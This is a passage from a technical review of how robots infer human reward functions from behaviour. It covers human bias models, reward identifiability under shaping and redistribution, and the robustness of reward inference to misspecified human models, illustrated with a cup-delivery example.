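Reddy and colleagues use several known tasks, because with only one the robot could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. They also try assuming that the person only expects outcomes that some available action can actually produce.

In a simulated grid world, maximum-entropy IRL recovered accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs, but not when it assumed the person knew the true dynamics. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The researchers used these beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go and to steer the craft there. The Lunar Lander experiment tested whether the method could help people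 fly, so the evidence that it improves inferred rewards comes from simulation. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, which is more plausible for someone who has already practised.

### When people teach

People may also behave differently because they know a robot is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal person, who simply does the task, with a pedagogic one, who tries to show what the reward is.

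Suppose a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement. A robot that initially considers both possibilities equally likely and sees the person on the pavement should conclude that the grass is off limits with probability 2/3 if the person is literal, and with certainty if the person is pedagogic. If the robot wrongly assumes that a literal person is teaching, it will therefore be certain that the grass is off limits when there is a 1/3 chance that it is allowed.

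Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never the better one to make. Let $U$ be the payoff that the person and the robot share, with the person listed first. Then

$$U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pedagogic})$$

The first step assumes that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as just doing the task. The second step holds because a literal robot is, by definition, the best response to a literal person. So if the robot has to be wrong about the person, interpreting them literally is safer.

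The test used data from 60 online participants, who moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants were told only to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. This second group tended to visit more of the safe colours and loop over them.

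As the proof predicts, the robot did worse when it expected teaching from literal people than when it took teachers literally. But the literal robot also did slightly better when people were teaching, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and found some support for this, but estimating each person's tendency to teach didn't help. They also found that a model of human behaviour can get better at predicting what people do while the robot using it gets worse at inferring what they want.

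### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the person's whole planning process instead of choosing a bias from a list. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network reproduces the person's behaviour, the robot can infer the person's reward function by adjusting the reward until the network's policy matches what the person did.

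Behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward from their planning, so this approach needs further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that the person plans in the same way on all similar tasks. They then add one of two others:

- The robot knows the true reward for some tasks. It trains the network on these and infers the rewards for the rest.
- The person is close to optimal. The robot first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

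They tested both versions on 14 × 14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator: an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each of these six. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. They scored each version by the true reward a robot earned when it planned with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the robot assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
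| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learned planning, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planning, demonstrator close to optimal | 86.4% |

All four used the same kind of neural network, so the comparison favours learning the bias. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the last method scored only 2.6%.

However, the network was an imperfect planner. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with a nearly exact calculation raised the score to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the method with known rewards. The exact calculation also did better on all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it did not account for their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from approximate planning far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

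That conclusion depends on the demonstrator. With noisy demonstrators, the exact calculation sometimes scored below 10%, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%, well below that of the learned planners. The task may also make biases look less harmful than they are. Shah and colleagues point out that a robot can do nearly perfectly by finding the best square and staying there, so a bias that changes only the person's route has little effect on the robot's score.

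### Biases that change over time

Shah and colleagues assume that a person's way of planning stays fixed, but someone new to a task will improve. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a robot can infer about a person's preferences while the person is still learning.

The first assumption is only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The robot can then find the best option by copying the person's latest choice, but it isn't guaranteed to learn anything else. An owner who takes the long route every morning meets this condition whether $w$ is 3 or 30.

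The robot can learn more if the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. It counts how often the person has chosen each option, takes the logarithm of each count and divides by $\beta$. Suppose the owner picks routes at random for 20 mornings and then takes the long one 73% of the time. This method gives $w$ = 2.8 after 100 mornings and 2.98 after 1,000. The early mistakes affect the estimate less and less, unlike those of the owner who always misjudges the long route.

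Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on the total error for such learners. The limits are loose if the person rarely chooses some option, and the method requires $\beta$ to be known. The work is purely theoretical, so it is not yet known whether real learners behave this way.

People may also look further ahead at some moments than at others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, train several policies on one shared reward, each explicitly counting rewards over a different number of steps. A second network sets how much weight each policy gets in the current state. They fitted the method to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, and tested it on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training. The table shows how often each method's most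 probable action matched the person's.

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, full horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, varying by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary within an episode added 3.0 percentage points in one task and 4.3 in the other, less than half of the total gain over standard IRL in each. Behaviour cloning, which does not infer a reward, still predicted people's actions best.

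The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Kim and colleagues' rewards correlated with those from standard IRL at an average of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of a single method agreed about as closely, at 0.80–0.85 in the crossing task and 0.83–0.88 on the highway. The improvement is therefore mainly in predicting what people do. Milli and Dragan found that better prediction needn't make a robot any better at inferring what people want.

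## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

A robot can't work out its owner's reward function from behaviour alone, even if its model of the owner is exactly right, biases included, and it has watched the owner long enough to know the probability of every action in every state.

The simplest rival explanation is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the owner's. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that any constant reward has the same effect. A robot that assumes optimal behaviour can therefore never rule out an owner who has no preferences. A robot that uses the Boltzmann-rational model can, because such an owner would take each route half the time, and the real one takes the long route on 73% of mornings. But many other rewards would still fit the owner's behaviour.

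### Three changes that preserve the ranking of policies

An engineer can change a reward in three ways without changing how it ranks policies:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any number for each state, except that it is zero where the task ends.
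- Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that there are no others. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. (The all-zero reward isn't equivalent to the owner's in this sense. It makes the owner's best policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too.)

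As an example of shaping, suppose a robot brings a cup from the kitchen to a desk. It can go straight there or stop at a shelf for a lid. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the potential be 2 in the kitchen, 10 at the shelf and 0 at the desk.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to desk | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| Kitchen to shelf | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 6 |
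| Shelf to desk | 6 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −4 |

Under the original reward, going straight to the desk returns 4 and going via the shelf returns −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. Under the shaped reward, the returns are 2 and 6 − 0.9 × 4 = 2.4. Shaping lowers both returns by 2, the kitchen's potential, so the shelf route is still better by 0.4. The shelf's own potential cancels out because the robot gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 on arrival and loses 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9.

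The two rewards describe very different owners. One dislikes the stop but likes having a lid on the cup, while the other loves visits to the shelf and is sorry when the cup arrives. Yet at $\beta$ = 1 both would go via the shelf 60% of the time.

### What each kind of data determines

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what a robot could learn from unlimited amounts of each kind of data. In the table, "noisy" means people make Boltzmann-rational errors with a known $\beta$.

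| Data | Changes to the reward that the robot can't detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, including all tied best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state, and any change to transitions nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Any change to impossible transitions |
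| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and changes to impossible transitions, and in some environments much more |

Optimal behaviour is compatible with the widest range of reward functions. The robot learns even less about the reward if it sees only the owner's trips, and not what the owner would do in states they never visit.

For a noisy demonstrator, Cao and colleagues calculated exactly how much is missing. They assume that the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for varying their actions. This model leaves the same ambiguity as the Boltzmann-rational one. Pick any value function $v$ you like, and exactly one reward gives it together with the observed policy $\pi$:

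$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Behaviour leaves one number in the reward undetermined for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy contains only 80 independent numbers, since the five action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the other 20 numbers in the reward could be anything.

Comparisons can reveal more about the reward if people judge fragments of trips. Comparing complete trips from the kitchen doesn't separate the two owners above, because the returns differ by 0.4 under both rewards. But the two rewards disagree about whether the single move from kitchen to shelf is better than the move from shelf to desk. The original reward gives the second move 7 more points, while the shaped reward gives the first move 10 more, so a few answers would tell the owners apart.

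This works only if people judge fragments by partial return, but in Knox and colleagues' delivery game, regret fitted people's answers better. Shaping lowers $V^*$ and $Q^*$ by the same amount, so it doesn't change regret. In the example both moves are optimal, so someone who judges by regret would call them equal under either reward, and the robot would learn nothing about which owner it serves.

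Noisy comparisons narrow down the reward function more than error-free ones do, because the errors are informative. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough answers to know precisely how often each one is given.

### When the surroundings change

If the robot works in the environment where it learned, the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these data sources determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy there. The exception is error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments, which can fail to do so when outcomes involve chance.

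Changing the discount factor alone can make a robot that has learned the shaped reward choose the wrong route. Suppose an engineer lowers $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.8 after the robot has learned this reward. Under the true reward, the trip via the shelf is now worth −1 + 0.8 × 6 = 3.8, so the robot should go straight to the desk for 4. The shaped reward gives 6 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.8 for the shelf and 2 for the desk, so the robot still goes to the shelf.

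New dynamics can do more damage. Suppose the robot attaches its rewards to actions, so that heading for the shelf earns 6, and then someone blocks the way. Each attempt now leaves the robot in the kitchen with another 6 points. Trying forever is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, compared with 2 for going to the desk, so the robot never delivers the cup. Its true return is −10, when it could have been 4.

A reward that depends on where the robot ends up could avoid this. Applying the shaping formula to a failed attempt gives −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −1.2, and the robot would go to the desk. But no attempt failed while the robot was learning, so the data don't constrain the reward for failure.

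Redistribution causes a similar problem even for outcomes the robot has seen. On the 4 s path, the cup drifts over the keyboard half the time. The true reward is −4 if it stays clear and −7 if it drifts. Swapping those two numbers leaves the average at −5.5, so the swap doesn't change anyone's choice of path. If the arm then wears out and the cup always drifts, the true value of the path is −7, worse than the long route's −6. A robot with the swapped rewards values the path at −4, so it takes the cup over the keyboard every time.

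Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, then wherever the dynamics have changed, the average reward for an action could be any number and still fit the old data. Skalse and Abate add that none of the standard models of human behaviour guarantees the right optimal policies after a change in dynamics or discounting, although they expect small changes to do little harm. Starting from a different state is safe if the robot learned the policy in every state.

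### Learning from several environments

The same dependence on the environment can help the robot. Our two owners behave identically at $\gamma$ = 0.9, but at $\gamma$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = 1 the one with the original reward goes via the shelf 45% of the time and the other 69%. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or with sufficiently different dynamics, can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments aren't different enough when shaping the reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can give the same new reward.

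Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that an engineer can run. With $n$ states, each environment leaves $n$ unknown values. Both sets of values must lead to the same reward, which gives a system of linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

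$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

where $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. A rank of $2n-1$ leaves one free number, the constant. That constant is harmless in a task that never ends, which is the case these theorems cover, but not in one that ends at a goal, as with the robot that wandered forever.

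The test needs accurate dynamics, because small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that it also fails, however many environments the robot sees, for any task with a variable that nobody's actions influence, such as the weather or the stock market. An owner who enjoys rain and one who hates it may behave identically, since neither can make it rain. This matters only if the robot gains control that the demonstrators lacked. For example, if the building set the temperature in every demonstration, a robot later given access to the thermostat may have no basis for choosing a temperature.

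Restricting the reward to a few features makes it easier to identify because there are fewer numbers to find, which is why the cup robot could get $w$ from a single table. The robot may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits the behaviour in two environments produces an optimal policy in a third.

Demonstrations take people's time, so it helps to choose the environments well. Villin and colleagues measure how much the demonstrator's policy in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly. If it wouldn't change at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can help. Their algorithm cycles through the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then selects the environments where further demonstrations are expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove that the remaining loss in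 a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations can't reduce it.

In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing the maze for each demonstration worked as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. This was without the initial cycling, which turned out to be longer than necessary. The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave plenty of room to move, the simulated demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is better than another. The mazes had only 49 positions, and scaling the method up is future work, but a robotics lab could apply the idea by moving objects or changing their weight between demonstrations.

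### Keeping every reward that fits

A robot can keep every reward that fits the behaviour instead of picking one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without a probabilistic human model. For each demonstrator, the engineer states an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on how far that demonstrator's average return falls short of the best possible. The robot then discards every reward under which any demonstrator falls short by more than their bound.

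The owner takes the short route 27% of the time. If $w$ is above 2, the owner loses an average of 0.27($w$ − 2) points per trip by sometimes taking the short route. If $w$ is below 2, the owner loses an average of 0.73(2 − $w$) points per trip by sometimes taking the long one. With a bound of $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 on this average loss, the robot keeps every $w$ from 1.59 to 3.11. If the robot also observes a housemate who wants the same things, takes the short route one morning in ten and has a bound of 0.1, the range narrows to 1.89–3.

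More demonstrators can only shrink the set, and none of them has to be nearly optimal if together they cover enough of the task. But $w$ = 2 always stays in the set, because both routes are then equally good. In any task, constant rewards stay in the set for the same reason. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be poor, such as random choice. For the cup this gives $w$ = 3, the true value, but only because the housemate's bound was exactly right.

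In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to handle only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while for maximum-entropy IRL it stayed near 0.55. A constant reward would have a shortfall of zero, so this measure alone doesn't show that a reward ranks good behaviour above bad. A second test, with a language model, is a better check of that. Five demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools, and the learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. A constant reward would score 50%, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%.

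The method's weak point is its bounds. If the engineer had declared $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 for the owner, the robot would have kept only values from 1.86 to 2.37 and excluded the true one. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance, but acknowledge that a more principled method is needed.

### A planner and a reward

All of this assumes that the robot is given a model of how people turn wants into behaviour, or at least of how badly they do it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the robot could infer if it had to work that out too. They describe a person as a pair, a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, where the planner is the rule that turns any reward into a policy. The robot's human model is meant to approximate this planner. Behaviour reveals only the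 resulting policy, $p(R)$. For every reward there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour, so the robot can't learn anything about the reward from behaviour without assumptions about the planner.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person gets a point for each action they actually take and nothing for any other, and they maximise this perfectly. Every slip was exactly what they wanted.
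- The person loses a point for each action they take, and they are a perfect minimiser, who always picks the worst action available.
- The person has the true reward and the true planner with both signs reversed.

For the cup, the last pair is an owner who likes delays and likes having the cup over the laptop. This owner values the short route at 7 and the long one at 6, but picks the one they prefer only 27% of the time. Rearranging the table won't help the robot tell this owner from the real one, because both choose each route equally often at every table. In this respect the problem is worse than shaping, which can often be resolved by observing the owner in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its loss under some reward that fits the evidence is at least half the largest loss any policy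 could have.

The obvious answer is to prefer simple explanations, since "they want the opposite and always get it wrong" sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The first three absurd pairs need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
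3. Reversing both signs takes hardly any code, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.
4. The true pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. People's willingness to pay, for example, shifts with irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

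The last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. But the third step alone is enough to leave a robot with no reason to choose one action over another, because a robot that considers $R$ and −$R$ equally likely expects an average reward of zero from every action.

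### Breaking the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People constantly judge what others want and which of their actions were mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and didn't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number will be enough for a robot to learn the rest from data.

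In the cup example, the robot can rule out all four absurd pairs if it assumes only that the owner's reward depends on nothing but seconds and passes over the laptop, and that the owner takes the better route more often than the worse one. Kim and colleagues' bounds can also rule out the reversed owner, who falls short by 0.73 points per trip, more than the 0.3 allowed.

Other evidence about people can help too. Shah and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to learn people's biases, though they had to assume that the biases carry over to other tasks. The owner could also say that they don't want coffee in the keyboard. But speaking is also behaviour, and an owner who wanted coffee in the keyboard but got everything backwards would say the same thing. The robot has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is surely reasonable, but the robot can't have learned it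 from behaviour alone.

The main drawback of such assumptions is that engineers can't test them in the usual way, by checking how well a model predicts new data, because the rival pairs make identical predictions.

The assumptions also include someone's opinion about what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Few people would object to a robot assuming that the laptop's owner usually takes the route they prefer. But for the smoker who wishes to quit, the assumption determines whether each cigarette counts as a preference or a lapse, and no record of how much they smoke could show that the assumption is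 wrong.

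## From an error in the human model to an error in the reward

No human model describes people exactly, so a robot that learns a reward from human behaviour always relies on a somewhat misspecified model. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, then improving the model will steadily improve the reward. But if a tiny error can make the reward completely wrong, it is hard to see how any realistic model could be good enough.

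Two mathematical analyses reach results that seem opposed but are compatible, because they measure errors differently and make different assumptions about what the robot already knows. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard human models tolerate very few kinds of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the model guarantees a small error in the reward, under conditions they think many real biases satisfy.

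### What it takes for a model to be robust

Skalse and Abate call the robot's human model $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$, the process that really produces the person's behaviour, if four conditions hold:

- If $f$ produces the same behaviour from one reward as $g$ does from another, the two rewards are equivalent. Whatever reward the robot infers is then equivalent to the true one.
- If $f$ produces the same behaviour from two rewards, they are equivalent. This means the robot would also succeed if its model were right.
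- $f$ can produce every behaviour that $g$ can, so the robot never sees anything its model rules out.
- $f$ and $g$ differ for at least one reward, since otherwise nothing is misspecified.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Under either definition, the conditions must hold for every possible reward function, so one counterexample shows that a model isn't robust.

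Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model tolerates. Cao and colleagues used the third model in the table, maximum causal entropy, which includes a bonus for varied actions.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and the likeliest actions are always the best ones | A wrong β |
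| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The optimality model assumes that a person always takes the best available action, so it doesn't allow for any mistakes. If the person takes a worse action, the robot wrongly concludes that it was the best. Even when the model is correct, the person's choices don't determine the full ranking of actions.

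The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust to error. Suppose the owner of the laptop takes the better route 60% of the time, however much better it is. This behaviour isn't Boltzmann-rational, but the owner's most likely choice is always the best route, so a robot that assumes $\beta$ = 1 still learns which route to take. But it learns little else, because it infers $w$ = 2.4 whether the true value is 3 or 30.

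The owner who believes the long route takes 7.5 s doesn't meet the condition, because they usually take the short route even though the long one is better. The robot therefore carries the cup over the laptop every morning.

Preserving the full ranking of policies is much harder, because the robot then has to get the relative sizes of the differences right. Suppose three routes are worth 0, −1 and −2. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta$ = 1 would choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, but the real person chooses them 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. The robot gets the order of the routes right but infers values of about 0, −1 and −4. It therefore prefers always taking the middle route to alternating between the best and the worst, whereas the person values both policies equally. A wrong $\beta$ doesn't cause this problem, because it multiplies every difference by the same number.

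The Boltzmann-rational model's simple condition doesn't apply to the maximum causal entropy model, because that model's most likely action needn't be the best one. For example, someone who values variety may prefer a turn that leads to three decent routes over one that leads to the single best route.

The robot also has to know how much the person discounts future rewards and what they expect their actions to do. Skalse and Abate proved that if it is wrong about either, none of these models guarantees even the right optimal policies. They found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to tell from behaviour which one a person used. They supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give similar policies, but their definition does not allow for degrees of equivalence between rewards.

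### A small quirk with a large effect

Hong and colleagues measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true values of the reward's parameters $\theta$. For the cup, this is the squared error in $w$. They measure the model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio between a choice's real probability and its probability in the robot's model. The divergence is 0 for a perfect model.

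Hong and colleagues first show that a very small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any human model and any dataset, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible.

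In their example, the person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r(a;\theta) = a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$$

with $\theta$ also between 0 and 1. When $\theta$ is near 0 the person likes low numbers, and when it is near 1 they like high ones. Suppose the robot sees a single choice, 0.99. The Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta$ = 1 leads it to infer that $\theta$ is close to 1. (Hong and colleagues use a choice of exactly 1, but the reward there is zero for every $\theta$, so the example needs a slightly lower number.)

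Now suppose that people with $\theta$ below 0.001 follow the Boltzmann-rational model except in a window of width $10^{-12}$ around 0.99, where every number is a billion times more likely than the model predicts. These people choose a number in the window about once in 1,700 choices, and the divergence from the model is only about 0.01. But no number is more likely for them than 0.99. Someone who knew about this exception would infer from the same choice that $\theta$ is near 0, so the robot's estimate of $\theta$ is off by almost the entire range.

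Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because they had to place the quirk exactly at the action in the dataset. A person who likes 0.99 that much would normally also like 0.98. Although 0.99 is this person's most likely single choice, a robot that watched for longer would see mostly low numbers.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues then prove a more hopeful result for the average dataset:

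$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true reward, and $D$ is the divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity: as the reward parameters change, each action's log-probability must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. The best-fitting parameters are then at the top of a clear peak.

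With unlimited data, the proof is short:

1. The robot chooses the parameters under which the observed behaviour has the highest average log-probability according to its model.
2. No probabilities fit the person's behaviour better than the real ones, and at $\theta^*$ the model falls short of that best fit by exactly $D$. So the robot's choice can beat $\theta^*$ by at most $D$.
3. Because the curve bends downwards at a rate of at least $c$, $\theta^*$ must score at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ less than the peak.
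4. This shortfall can't exceed $D$, which gives the bound.

Hong and colleagues also state the bound for finite datasets. However, the last step of that proof averages over behaviour under the inferred reward, whereas the data come from behaviour under the true reward.

In the cup example, suppose the engineer knows that $w$ is between 0 and 5, which makes $c$ about 0.045. An owner with $w$ = 3 who believes that the long route takes 6.1 s chooses it 71% of the time instead of 73%. The divergence is 0.001, and the bound on the error in $w$ is 0.21, while the actual error is 0.1. For the owner who believes it takes 7.5 s, the divergence is 0.27, the bound is 3.5 and the actual error is 1.5. The bound is fairly tight in both cases, at about twice the actual error.

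If $w$ could be as large as 10, however, $c$ would fall to 0.0003. An owner with such a large $w$ almost never takes the short route, so their choices hardly change with $w$. The limit for the 7.5 s owner would then be 40, four times the width of the range.

Log-concavity can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. But they also give a 3 × 3 grid in which going up from the centre is best when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, and not when it is between 4 and 6. A robot that often sees the person go up could explain this with either range of $\theta$, and a small error in its model could make it choose the wrong one.

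### What the bound says about two biases

To apply the result, an engineer needs to know how far a given bias moves behaviour away from the model. Hong and colleagues calculated this for false beliefs about dynamics and for myopia. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. Then

$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P \qquad\text{and}\qquad D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

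The first formula is for false beliefs. Each action in each state has a total error, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities of its possible outcomes, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest of these totals. The second formula is for myopia. In it, $\tilde\gamma$ is the discount factor the robot assumes and $\gamma^*$ is the one the person uses.

Both formulas guarantee that the divergence disappears as the bias does, but their bounds are too loose to tell us much about biases of a realistic size. With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, a dynamics error of 0.01 (half a percentage point of misplaced probability) gives a bound of 8. A model that expected all four actions equally often would have a divergence of at most 1.4 from any person. The dynamics bound falls below 1.4 only when the error is below 0.0017. If the person discounts at 0.89 and the robot assumes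 0.9, the myopia formula gives a bound of 7.3.

The bounds loosen quickly for more patient people. The gridworlds in Hong and colleagues' experiments had 5 actions, a top reward of 3 and $\gamma$ = 0.98, so a dynamics error of 0.01 gives a bound of 750.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than their formulas. The first experiments used three 8 × 4 gridworlds. A simulated person could settle at a waypoint worth 1 point or head for a distant goal worth 3, past lava that would trap them with nothing. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The robot had to infer the goal's value, and assumed the person was noisily optimal.

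Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping. They headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer, so the goal looked more valuable than it was. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint. Hong and colleagues increased each bias gradually and computed the person's behaviour exactly. In all three gridworlds, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred value. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same false belief changed behaviour more in one grid than in another.

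They repeated the test in the game Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others had stopped training before they mastered the game. Reward error again rose and fell with the divergence.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended not to account properly for gravity, and they crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the robot a series of human models, each a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation policy. As the share of the imitation policy grew, the error in the inferred position shrank smoothly.

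Only this experiment used real human behaviour, and it is somewhat artificial because the imitation policy represented the people and every model in the series was a step directly towards that policy. A psychologist improving a human model has no such target, and could fix one bias while making another worse. In all the experiments, the robot also had to infer only a single number. It was given the location of the goal and had to infer its value, or was given that the pilot wanted to land and had to infer the position of the pad.

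### Why the two analyses disagree

If the owner believes, as before, that the long route takes 6.1 s, the robot's estimate of $w$ is too low by 0.1, whatever $w$ is. By Hong and colleagues' measure, this is a small error from a small misspecification. But Skalse and Abate would say that the model isn't robust, because the error reverses the ranking of the two routes for owners whose true $w$ is between 2 and 2.1. If $w$ is 2.05, the robot infers 1.95 and takes the short route when the long one is better, though the owner loses only 0.05 points per trip.

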